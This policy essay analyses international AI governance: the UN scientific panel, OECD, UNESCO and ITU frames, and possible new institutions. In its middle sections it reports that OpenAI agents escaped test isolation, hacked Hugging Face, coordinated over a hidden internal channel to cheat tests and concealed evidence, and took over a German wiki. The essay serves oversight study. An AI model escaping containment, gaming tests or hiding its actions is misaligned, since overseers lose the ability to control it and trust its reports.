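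The Assembly had created the panel without a vote, but in February 2026 it voted on the panel's members and approved them by 117 to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate, even though the panel has no regulatory power. Supporting governments could answer that the Assembly has a very broad right to discuss international problems and ask for studies of them.

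The rule on nationality means that the United States and China, despite their lead in AI, can have at most four of the 40 members between them. This makes the panel more credible in countries that distrust both, and leaves room for people who study AI's effects in poorer countries. It also limits the number of members who know from experience how a frontier developer works. The panel can partly make up for this by setting up working groups and informally consulting outside experts.

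The panel's main task is to write an annual report that synthesises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It presented the first one in July 2026. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel may write, for instance, that safeguards often fail against skilled users and that experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control over AI, but it may not tell governments to ban the release of a model on those grounds.

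The panel's independence is valuable for frontier risks. The resolution includes no step for governments to approve the report's wording, so one sceptical government cannot delete a sentence about loss of control. An OECD recommendation, by contrast, needs every member to accept its text. But the panel has no right to obtain information from developers, and a synthesis of existing research will contain little about a danger that only a company's internal tests have revealed.

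An annual report can also become outdated quickly. The panel may add shorter briefs on particular themes, and its co-chairs may update the Assembly up to twice a year. If a new model changed the evidence on biological misuse in September, the panel could respond before the following summer, provided someone had published the evidence.

### The Global Dialogue and its consultation

The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days, open to companies, researchers and campaigners as well as governments. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit. The Dialogue's mandate includes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and "robust human oversight", so participants could discuss loss of control under it. The mandate also covers human rights, open models, compatible national rules and help for developing countries, which leaves little time for each topic.

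The formal product of the Geneva meeting is a summary by its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The resolution does not provide for a negotiated declaration. No government had to accept the summary, so it could record disagreement honestly, but nobody has to act on it. The co-chairs also choose the main topics of each dialogue, which gives these two diplomats more influence over the agenda than any expert on the panel has.

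The UN received more than 1,500 submissions in a consultation for the dialogue. Governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity building here means helping countries that lack computing power, skills and access to AI.

Governments had good reasons to put capacity building first. Most countries have no frontier developer and cannot order one to test its models, but they can ask the UN for training or help obtaining computers. Their voters may also notice the lack of useful AI in schools and clinics sooner than the risk of a catastrophe. A minister who ranks capacity building first may still worry about loss of control but think that the US and Chinese governments have to deal with it.

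People chose whether to write, and organisations that work on AI safety had a strong reason to do so, so the other groups' preference for safety does not measure world opinion. But the result is still informative about how agendas form, because everyone was responding to the same mandate. The resolution lists safety first among the dialogue's topics and capacity building second, so nothing in it required governments to prefer capacity building.

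Governments' preferences are likely to carry more weight than their share of the submissions suggests, because governments vote on the mandate and supply much of the money. The Assembly asked the UN's staff to support the panel and the dialogue "within existing resources" and encouraged voluntary contributions. The resolution also encourages UN agencies to use the work of both bodies for capacity building, but it has no similar paragraph on safety. An official with a small budget could therefore follow these instructions without ever organising a session on dangerous capabilities.

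Some work can serve both priorities. Training people to read a developer's safety tests builds a country's capacity and helps it protect itself. However, the resolution's examples of capacity-building are high-performance computing and access to applications, so someone would have to propose a broader reading. The best opportunity to do so is the second dialogue, in New York in 2027, whose co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The results of those consultations will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue.

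## Whether the inherited frames suit frontier AI risks

An organisation that may lawfully discuss frontier AI can still miss a danger if its staff describe AI in terms that suited older systems. The argument that this is happening has four steps:

1. An organisation's frame decides what it counts as a risk and what it accepts as evidence.
2. The main organisations formed their frames between 2016 and 2021, around systems already in use and harms such as bias, loss of privacy and lost jobs.
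3. Frontier risks are different. They come from general capabilities, can arise before release, may have no precedent and depend on facts that a few companies keep to themselves.
4. These organisations will therefore overlook frontier risks or misclassify them.

The last step is a prediction that can be checked against a serious incident in July 2026. Checking it is worthwhile only if the other three steps are reasonably sound.

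### Do frames decide what people notice?

In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding examined 714 policy documents that the UN, NATO, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the OECD produced between 2016 and March 2024. They found that each organisation first approached AI through its traditional mandate: development for the UN, security for NATO, trade for the WTO and policy coordination for the OECD.

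This is good evidence that an organisation's purpose shapes how it describes a new technology. It is weaker evidence about what officials fail to notice, because a study of themes in documents can easily miss a subject that none of the documents mentions. The evidence is also limited because over half of the documents came from the OECD and the researchers used ChatGPT to help sort them.

Turobov and colleagues concluded that the organisations' approaches complement each other. They recommended cooperation in farming, education, health, the environment and cybersecurity, where they saw clear benefits and few security concerns. But complementary approaches can still leave out the same issue. For example, trade and development officials might fully agree about AI in farming without asking whether AI agents follow instructions.

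A case at OpenAI shows more directly how a category can affect what people report. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site and used it as a message board and a base for cheating in tests. OpenAI discussed the episode publicly only after Reuters had reported it. According to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026), the company explained that the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI also said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, its term for unintended behaviour by AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026).

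The explanation may have been partly an excuse, since executives were dealing with the fallout from a much larger incident at the time. But it could serve as one only because the company's reporting practice had a category for break-ins and none for agents that organise themselves on someone else's website.

A defender of the existing organisations could reply that their principles are broad enough to cover new risks. The OECD's rule against unreasonable safety risks and UNESCO's call for risk assessment both apply to systems that nobody had imagined when governments adopted these principles. In October 2026, *When AI Agents Cross the Line*, from Lebanon's National Human Rights Commission, applied an old frame to a new danger by treating a UN warning about AI agents as a question of human control and human rights.

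However, the Lebanese commission was responding to scientists who had already identified the danger. Its human rights frame could help explain why losing control would matter, but other people had to discover that agents were disobeying instructions. Organisations can usually apply a broad principle to a case once somebody has presented it. The first step of the argument is therefore too strong. Frames influence what people look for, but they rarely stop an organisation from discussing a danger that others have pointed out.

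### What the older principles had in common

Two comparisons of early AI principles support the claim about when the frames took shape. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 documents in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). Transparency appeared in 73, fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60 and privacy in 47. Some of the documents that covered avoiding harm mentioned hacking and cyberwarfare, so misuse did receive some attention.

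Jessica Fjeld and colleagues compared 36 documents in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020). All of them covered fairness, and 69% covered human control of technology. That theme included a person's right to have a human review an automated decision, or to opt out of one, which is different from keeping control of an AI system. A bank can offer every loan applicant a human reviewer and still be unable to stop an AI agent that hides what it is doing. An official who reads "human control" in an old text may therefore wrongly think that it already covers loss of control.

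The best objection to this part of the argument is that the frames have changed since then. The OECD added a provision on overriding harmful systems in 2024, after the Bletchley summit. It has also revised the questionnaire it runs for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct to include direct questions to companies about AI agents. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, of the 31 organisations that have reported, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those describe specific practices for identifying the risks.

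Only eight of the 26 describe assessing the whole system around a model, including its tools, its memory and the other systems it connects to. Others may do so without mentioning it. The companies' answers are also self-reported, as in the first version of the questionnaire. Still, the OECD has added a question that would prompt a developer to think about agents without needing a new treaty.

What counts as acceptable evidence is changing too. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a December 2026 post on the OECD's website, was prompted by agents from several companies escaping their tests. It argues that the usual method, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, works poorly when nobody can estimate either with confidence.

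A simple calculation supports the paper's argument. If an accident would kill a million people, and experts put its yearly probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected loss is between 100 and 10,000 lives a year. That range is too wide for a finance ministry to decide how much to spend. The paper instead recommends reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread and preserving the ability to adapt. These recommendations are its authors' personal views, and the OECD has not adopted them as policy.

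The claim about the frames' origins is therefore historically sound, but it is increasingly out of date as a description of the OECD. The timing is still a problem because the changes followed ChatGPT, Bletchley and the escapes of 2026. Learning from events is sensible for accidents that leave time for a second attempt, but it would not work for a strict loss of control, after which nobody could revise anything.

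### Present harms and frontier risks

Some critics think organisations should not adopt the frontier frame at all. In March 2023 the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a statement against an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that regulators should concentrate on harms that companies already cause, such as exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. They also objected that talk of powerful future machines can distract from the responsibility of identifiable people for decisions they are making now.

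In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. In three survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants, people who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about present harms. This is reassuring about public opinion, but organisations have limited budgets, and a committee that funds two new posts on loss of control may have to cut two posts on discrimination.

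Many developing countries have a different complaint. UN India's *AI explained*, a summary of the UN panel's first report, notes that these countries often depend on technology they cannot build, inspect, audit or adapt. Their governments put capacity building first in the UN's consultation, and they could reasonably suspect that rules about catastrophic risk will mainly protect the countries that already lead. But a government that cannot inspect a model is also poorly equipped to notice that it is dangerous, so lack of capacity is another reason to worry about frontier risks.

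Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, consider a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They expect companies to check that a system works reliably on less important tasks before trusting it with dangerous ones. Companies usually treat new machinery this way, which is a good reason to doubt scenarios in which a single untested system suddenly runs everything. However, this practice offers less protection when the test itself is dangerous.

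Governments are also divided. The Standard reported that President Trump has dismissed warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence. On 21 September 2026, 22 countries declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to FinanzNachrichten's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. By comparison, 193 members supported UNESCO's Recommendation.

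The comparison is unfair to the declaration, which Finland's president and Norway's prime minister promoted on the sidelines of a busy UN meeting, while UNESCO's members had negotiated for months. But a broad frame probably does attract more governments, because a text that offers help with schools, languages and jobs gives almost all of them a reason to accept it.

A wide frame can still include frontier risks. beSpacific's *UN – Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks* lists seven domains in the UN panel's first report, including health, the economy, human rights, culture and security. The report also plainly addressed losing control of AI agents. The risk in a wide frame is that a serious danger gets very little space, but editors and chairs can correct that.

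Most of these critics disagree about which risks deserve priority. They could be right about that even if frontier risks do not resemble biased software or lost jobs, so the third step of the argument largely holds. However, its claim that all of these dangers lack precedent is no longer true, because researchers gained real cases of agents escaping their tests in 2026.

### The breach of Hugging Face

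Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The tests were supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around that isolation and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, then Hugging Face's systems. The main model involved was one OpenAI used only internally.

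About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal tool not meant for communication between them. They were trying to cheat on the tests, and some hid the evidence. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI attributed it to its own models on 21 July, according to the AI Incident Database's timeline.

OpenAI later concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The two diagnoses lead to different fixes. A security engineer would improve isolation, password handling and monitoring, while an alignment researcher would ask why training had produced agents that cheat and hide it, and would expect the next model to look for a new way out.

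Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI escapes the sandbox* (2026) offers a third description, from Steven Wolfe-Pereira, who heads an AI governance network and saw a failure of corporate oversight rather than an escape by a machine. His work gives him an interest in that conclusion, but his description is compatible with the other two, since managers decide how much isolation to pay for and which models to train.

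### Four organisations and one breach

The table applies the four questions of fit to the breach.

| | OECD | UNESCO | ITU | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes, over economic dangers and under its AI standard | Yes over the ethics; doubtful over rules for a company's tests | Yes over networks; doubtful over what agents learn in training | Yes, because the tests were civilian |
| Instrument | Principles, an incident monitor and a voluntary questionnaire | Principles and assessment forms | Voluntary technical standards | Reports and short briefs that may not prescribe policy |
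| Frame | Partial: an incident, but labelled a malfunction | Partial: human oversight, with AI agency treated as a misconception | Partial: secure networks and the identity of agents | Good: goals that conflict with people's intentions |
| Access | Press reports and companies' own answers | No right to company records | No right to company records, but contact with some suppliers | No right to company records |
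| What it did | Logged the breach in its monitor; published a post on uncertainty in December | Has staff in the panel's secretariat | Has staff in the panel's secretariat | Published a brief on 21 September |

The OECD's monitor recorded the breach in two entries, so anyone counting entries could easily have counted it twice. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated the day of OpenAI's disclosure and attributes the cyberattack to a malfunction during testing. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) calls the breach both misuse and malfunction, and dates it to 22 July, when the intrusion was already over. Software wrote both summaries, and the OECD warns readers not to treat them as its official view.

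"Malfunction" is a defensible label for loss of control, and the International AI Safety Report also puts it under that heading. But the label can mislead, as the UN panel's brief explains in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. Making an ordinary AI system more competent often helps if it gives wrong answers because it lacks knowledge, but can make the problem worse if an agent is competently pursuing a goal that conflicts with what people want. A government that treats both as malfunctions could choose a remedy that strengthens the behaviour it wants to stop.

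UNESCO's guidance treats AI agency as a misconception, which is harder to reconcile with the panel's concern that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. An official who followed the guidance might dismiss an accurate report of the breach as science fiction. UNESCO's form also fits this case poorly because it is mainly for buyers, and nobody was buying the model.

The ITU's planned work on identifying agents would have done little here, because the trouble began inside the developer's own network.

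The panel had the most suitable frame. In the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, says that people could lose control of an AI system when it has a goal they did not intend, enough ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that do not stop it. These three conditions closely match those in the International AI Safety Report, which he also chairs. The General Assembly's resolution did not supply this analysis, so the panel seems to have acquired it largely through its members. Organisations can therefore change their frame by appointing different people.

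The panel called neglected cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" of the breach, but considered the agents' training a more serious concern. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not take the uncertainty as a sign that people would stay in control.

The duty not to prescribe policy has proved looser than it sounds. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes a strictly scientific and non-political mandate, yet the UN's own news service presented the brief under the headline *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026). One panel member said in the press release that new safeguards were needed. A finding that existing safeguards are failing is very close to policy advice.

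### Why the right frame did not prevent the breach

The panel had described the danger before it happened. The Kurdish news outlet Rudaw reported that the panel's first report, published in early July, included the sentence "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". In 2025 the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI had also urged the international policy community to respond quickly to risks from interacting agents.

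Neither warning could have stopped the breach. The relevant behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, and no one on the panel had a right to know about it. Had they known, they could have written a brief but not ordered OpenAI to stop the tests. This strongly supports the objection that weak instruments and poor access matter more than frames.

Outside researchers' access depended on OpenAI even after the breach. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two research firms, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July only. Their 91-page analysis is far more informative than a press report, but OpenAI chose the week they examined, and the behaviour had begun two months earlier.

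The UN had a similar experience. Its trade and development agency, UNCTAD, disclosed in September that OpenAI had notified it of activity that targeted its statistics site more than 16,000 times between April and June. Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N.* (2026) reported that no confidential information was compromised and that UNCTAD called for mandatory reporting. The case was much milder than the breach of Hugging Face. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* describes a researcher's indirect evidence linking the traffic to OpenAI, and notes that the agents were seeking public data. UNCTAD has no mandate for AI safety, but it identified the problem of access as soon as its own website was affected.

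The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* also suggests that instruments are a large part of the problem. The institute, which campaigns for action on extreme AI risks, divides international AI governance into seven parts, including safety standards, red lines and technical cooperation. It found no existing initiatives on two of them, emergency response and ways of checking compliance. The UN panel was created after this mapping, but it has no power to respond to emergencies or check compliance. Governments have apparently found it easier to describe safe AI than to decide who would act in an AI emergency.

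Frames still matter, though, because people who have all the facts also need to recognise which ones are alarming. OpenAI had complete access to its own tests and the legal right to stop them, but it still missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Commercial pressure may explain some of this.

The prediction that existing bodies would overlook or misclassify the danger was therefore only partly right. The OECD noticed the breach but classified it unhelpfully, while the UN panel noticed it and explained it well. Neither could have known about the danger in time to prevent it.

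### A biased hiring system

The older frames look much better suited to the kind of problem they were written for. Suppose a large employer uses software to choose candidates for interviews. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications, it selects 200 men and 120 women. The women's selection rate is 12%, which is 60% of the men's 20%. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 80% as a rough warning sign, so an inspector would have good reason to ask questions.

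Both the OECD and UNESCO list bias as a risk, and UNESCO's form would lead the employer to ask who might suffer from it. The employer's records of its decisions provide evidence. A researcher can also test for bias without the developer's permission by sending in matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The harm happens often enough for statistics to be useful, and a court can compensate the victims.

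The two organisations' instruments are just as voluntary here, but that matters much less because many countries already have discrimination laws, labour inspectors and courts. An official who reads the OECD's principles can apply them using existing powers. An international recommendation can be very useful when national authorities only need guidance on where to look for problems.

### A dangerous model that stays inside the company

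Suppose a developer trains a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon and decides not to sell it. Several hundred engineers use it every day to speed up their research. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but a thief could copy the model or an angry employee could misuse it.

The OECD and UNESCO principles formally apply because both cover development, but there is no buyer to fill in UNESCO's form and no news story for the OECD's monitor to find. The developer could answer the Hiroshima questionnaire honestly by describing its general safety practices without mentioning this model. The ITU's standards would at most help secure the network. The Council of Europe's convention, once in force, might exempt the work as research. The UN panel could describe the danger in general terms but would have no way to learn that it was present at this developer.

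Nearly every organisation fails here, mainly because it lacks access. A better description of biological misuse would not help anyone identify which company to visit. The breach of Hugging Face was also a case of this kind until July, because it mainly involved an internal model whose behaviour outsiders could not see. It became public because the agents attacked a company that noticed and disclosed the attack. If they had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, the public might have learned about it much later, or never.

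OpenAI's later disclosures make this quite plausible. In September it began publishing regular reports on unexpected behaviour by its models. The earliest of the first six cases dated from October 2025, and the company had acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties made them public, according to The Standard. Regular reports are an improvement, but OpenAI still decides what goes into them and said the first set was not comprehensive.

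### Matching the remedy to the failure

If the OECD's monitor had classified the breach as misalignment, governments would have had a clearer record, but the breach would still have happened. An outside authority might well have prevented the breach if it had seen the warning signs in June and had the power to pause the tests.

| What failed | How it failed in July 2026 | Who can put it right |
|---|---|---|
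| Frame | A monitor put a misaligned goal in the same category as an ordinary fault | Staff and expert advisers, often without a vote |
| Competence | The ITU had no clear authority over how companies train agents | Member states |
| Instrument | No international body could require safer tests or halt them | Member states, or national legislators |
| Access | Outsiders did not know what had been happening since May | Developers, or governments that can compel them |

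The remedies at the top of the table are generally easier to adopt than those at the bottom. An organisation can add "agents" to a questionnaire within months, and may be tempted to announce that it has responded to the risk. The change may be worthwhile, but it leaves outsiders as dependent on the company as before. The UN panel's brief has a similar limitation. Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures* expects the panel's findings to inform the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, ten months after the breach, but neither the panel nor the dialogue can give orders.

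Frames matter most when a government writes one into a rule about access. A law requiring developers to report "security incidents" would have covered the breach of Hugging Face but, by OpenAI's account, not the German wiki. The EU's reporting duty could miss the early signs in the same way. If a law had used the OECD's wider definition of a hazard and named agents that evade their restrictions as an example, an inspector would have had a reason to make inquiries in May rather than in July.

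## How mandates are enlarged, and the case for new institutions

No international body had the power to halt the tests that led to the breach of Hugging Face, or the right to know about them. Governments could change that by enlarging the mandate of an existing organisation or by creating a new one. They have done both for other dangers, in one case within seven weeks.

### Five routes to a wider role

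The routes differ mainly in how many governments have to agree and whether they have to ratify the result at home.

| Route | Who has to agree | How long one example took |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an old mandate more widely | Most members, with no determined opponent | UNESCO went from its first bioethics committee in 1993 to a text on AI ethics in 2021 |
| Revising an instrument | Members, under the usual voting rule | The OECD added a clause on overriding harmful systems six months after the Bletchley summit |
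| Accepting a task from another forum | The forum's governments, then the organisation's members | The OECD opened its questionnaire 16 months after the G7 adopted the Hiroshima code |
| Amending the founding treaty | Often two-thirds of members, first in a vote and then by ratification | Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved two-year budgets in 1999, but too few had ratified the change by 2025 |
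| Creating a new body | The states that set it up | The UN's scientific panel published its first report 22 months after governments agreed to create it |

The easiest way to enlarge a mandate is to interpret it more broadly, because members don't have to sign a new agreement. ITU members did this when they adopted a benchmarking standard for foundation models under a telecommunications mandate. But the interpretation has to stay within the limits on implied powers, and members can try to reverse it, as the United States did before the Doha conference. It also cannot oblige a company to hand over test results.

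Revising an instrument changes what governments have promised to do, though a revised recommendation is still not binding. When another forum gives an institution a task, it can also provide a better description of the problem and the political backing to work on it, as the G7 did for the OECD through the Hiroshima framework. But governments outside the forum, such as China's, have little reason to feel responsible for the result.

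Amending an organisation's founding treaty settles most doubts about its legal competence. An amendment to UNESCO's constitution needs a two-thirds vote, and if it changes the organisation's aims or adds duties for members, two-thirds of the members must also accept it before it takes effect. An IAEA amendment on a routine budgeting matter has stalled, which suggests that neglect can delay a treaty change as well as opposition can.

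The founders of a new body can give it any powers they are willing to accept, but strong powers take longer to negotiate. The UN panel was set up fairly quickly because it cannot give orders. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, in December 1953, but its statute only took effect in July 1957. Most countries had no duty to accept its inspections until the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970.

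### The Financial Action Task Force after September 2001

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering. The G7 created it in Paris in July 1989, mainly to deal with drug money. The FATF has no founding treaty, and the OECD does not run it, though its secretariat works from the OECD's headquarters. It issued 40 recommendations in 1990 and extended them beyond drug money in 1996. Its members also review each other by sending officials from several countries to visit a member, study its laws, question its banks and police, and write a report that the whole membership discusses.

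After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered all states to make the financing of terrorism a crime. The Financial Action Task Force met in Washington on 29 and 30 October, added terrorist financing to its mandate and issued eight new recommendations. In 2008 its members extended the mandate to the financing of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and in 2012 the task force issued a standard on the subject.

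The shock of the attacks only partly explains how quickly the task force's mandate was enlarged. Money launderers hide where money came from, whereas terrorists may use honestly earned money and hide where it is going. But both leave traces in bank records, so the task force could keep the same standards on customer checks and the same system of reviews. It also had no treaty to amend before taking on the new work.

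The task force cannot fine anyone, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) found that listed countries criminalised terrorist financing faster than others. However, the task force's own review in 2022 found that many countries were still poor at putting their new laws into practice.

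A similar body for frontier AI would review governments rather than companies. Reviewers visiting a country with a large developer could ask whether the country's safety institute is allowed to test models before release, how many it tested last year and what happened when a company refused. They would not need to see the models, so the developer would risk exposing fewer trade secrets.

The lists would probably be less effective for AI than for banking. A small country fears losing access to foreign banks, but the United States has little reason to fear a listing while other countries want its models. A country that banned models from poorly supervised developers would have to go without them, and its companies would complain.

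### Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

The IAEA's history is closer to the problem of internal models. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections of their nuclear material. Before 1991, inspectors mostly checked that the material a government had declared was where it was supposed to be. They regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme in other buildings there and at other sites.

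The programme came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the Security Council gave inspectors much wider rights to search the country. The IAEA's agreements with states already covered all their nuclear material, whether declared or not, so the agency had some legal authority to look for hidden activity, but it lacked information and access.

Its reform used two of the routes. In 1995 the governing board approved measures that the existing agreements already allowed, such as taking dust samples at places inspectors could visit anyway. Other measures needed new consent from each state, so in May 1997 the board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must declare far more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can check these declarations with 24 hours' notice, or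 sometimes two hours' notice.

The protocol came six years after the discovery in Iraq, and governments then had to sign it. By 2025 about 140 states had it in force. Iran applied it voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times during disputes over its nuclear programme.

An evaluator who tests only the models a company submits is in much the same position as the inspectors at Tuwaitha. To find a dangerous model that the company uses only internally, evaluators would need a list of large training runs and internal models, and the right to check it. Checking would be harder than in the nuclear case, because a copied model fits on a few disks and leaves no particles like those from enriched uranium, which swabs can pick up years later. Inspectors might start with large data centres, which are easier to find because they need many chips and a great deal of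 electricity.

### Do the same conditions hold for frontier AI?

Three conditions helped in both cases: a shock, agreement among the major powers, and an organisation that already carried out reviews or inspections.

The Hugging Face breach was a shock for AI, but a mild one by comparison, since it killed nobody. It came in a year when political attention to AI was rising fast. At the UN's annual gathering in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But giving a speech commits a government to much less than accepting inspectors does, so the count is weak evidence that governments would give up any control.

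Agreement among the major powers is the weakest condition. In 1991 and 2001, the United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia) and China voted for the Security Council resolutions that started the changes, but none of them had to expose its own most valuable secrets. The 1991 resolution imposed inspections on Iraq, which had just lost a war, and even the Additional Protocol requires much less of the five recognised nuclear powers than of other states. Inspections of frontier AI would have to begin in the United States and China, so they would be more like international inspections of American and Chinese warheads, which governments have never agreed to.

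The third condition is partly met. No international inspectorate for AI exists, but some national institutes test models by agreement with the companies. The OECD also has experience with peer reviews, since its members examine each other's laws against foreign bribery. Members do not yet review each other's supervision of frontier AI developers, but they could start without amending the OECD's founding treaty. China and India are not members, so they would be reviewed only if they chose to take part.

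For now, the easier routes look more realistic than a treaty with inspections. A much worse incident could change that, but waiting for one is a poor way to prepare for a strict loss of control.

### One central body or many scattered ones

Lewis Ho and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), began with the functions that someone would need to perform, and existing institutions then performed few of them. The paper groups the functions into four possible bodies:

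- a commission that builds expert agreement on opportunities and risks
- an organisation that sets safety standards, helps countries apply them and might monitor compliance
- a partnership that gives more countries access to advanced AI
- a joint project for safety research

The proposal came partly from people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who might prefer one set of international rules to many national ones, but its list of functions is useful regardless. By late 2026 the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report covered most of the work proposed for the commission, and several bodies wrote standards. Nobody monitored compliance across borders, and no safety research project came close to the scale Ho and colleagues had in mind.

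A list of missing functions does not show that each needs a new institution. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp examined the history of trade, environmental and arms control bodies in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). A central organisation has more political weight, and it saves governments the cost of sending delegates to many separate meetings, which matters most to small states. It can also make forum shopping harder, where a government takes a proposal to whichever organisation is most likely to approve it. For example, a government might bring a standard to the ITU after it had failed elsewhere.

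But a central body may be slow and hard to reform, and strict rules tend to deter states from joining. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that design matters more than centralisation itself, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than several separate ones. They expected governance to remain split among separate bodies, and recommended watching whether those bodies coordinated on their own or proved inadequate.

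Scholars call such an arrangement a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one issue with no hierarchy among them. Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi favoured strengthening the existing complex in *Global AI governance* (2024). They pointed to rivalry between states, the poor condition of many international institutions and disagreement about priorities. Proposing a new organisation does not remove the rivalry, because the same states would have to consent to it. Existing bodies can adapt separately, and progress in one may encourage progress in another, as when the EU borrowed the OECD's definition of AI.

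This is a strong argument against waiting for a grand new treaty. It is less convincing about access to evidence, because better coordination among bodies that have no right to see a developer's test results would not give them that right. Overlap between bodies is useful when each has some of the evidence, but here the companies hold nearly all of it.

Some proposals fall between the two positions. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* recommends that governments quickly adopt a treaty with general aims and procedures, then add protocols on urgent problems, including one on global safety and security risks. Governments protected the ozone layer this way. They adopted a general convention with few firm duties in 1985, then added limits on harmful chemicals through the Montreal Protocol in 1987. But companies were developing substitutes for those chemicals, whereas a developer that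 stops a dangerous model may have nothing comparable to sell.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) instead proposed a bigger task for an existing body, the UN's Global Dialogue, which would aim for a roadmap with an annex on evaluating frontier AI. Regulators and the UN panel would help write common tests, shared categories of risk and thresholds for disclosure. This would avoid the cost of a new organisation, but the Dialogue's mandate provides only for a summary by its co-chairs, so governments would have to agree to negotiate the annex.

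Another plan is for governments to build advanced AI together. In November 2025 the Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented a blueprint by Yoshua Bengio and several European and Canadian institutes for pooling computers, data and talent. The governments involved would not need to ask a company for test results, because they would own the model. But the project would be very expensive, would give them no access to anyone else's models, and might add another competitor to the AI race.

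### The network of safety institutes

Governments have set up most of their new cooperation on frontier AI outside the older organisations. They resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety" in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). Britain and the United States soon founded institutes to test models, and a network of such institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

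The network's institutes have tested the same models jointly and compared their results. This matters because two testers can get different scores from one model just by wording the questions differently, and a common threshold would be meaningless if scores varied that way. The network has no treaty and no power over developers. Its members see unreleased models only when a company agrees or national law requires it.

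The institutes and their international network have gradually dropped the word "safety" from their names. In 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's new name leaves the purpose of the measurements open. It may also have helped to keep the United States involved, because a government that dislikes talk of AI safety can still take part in work on measurement.

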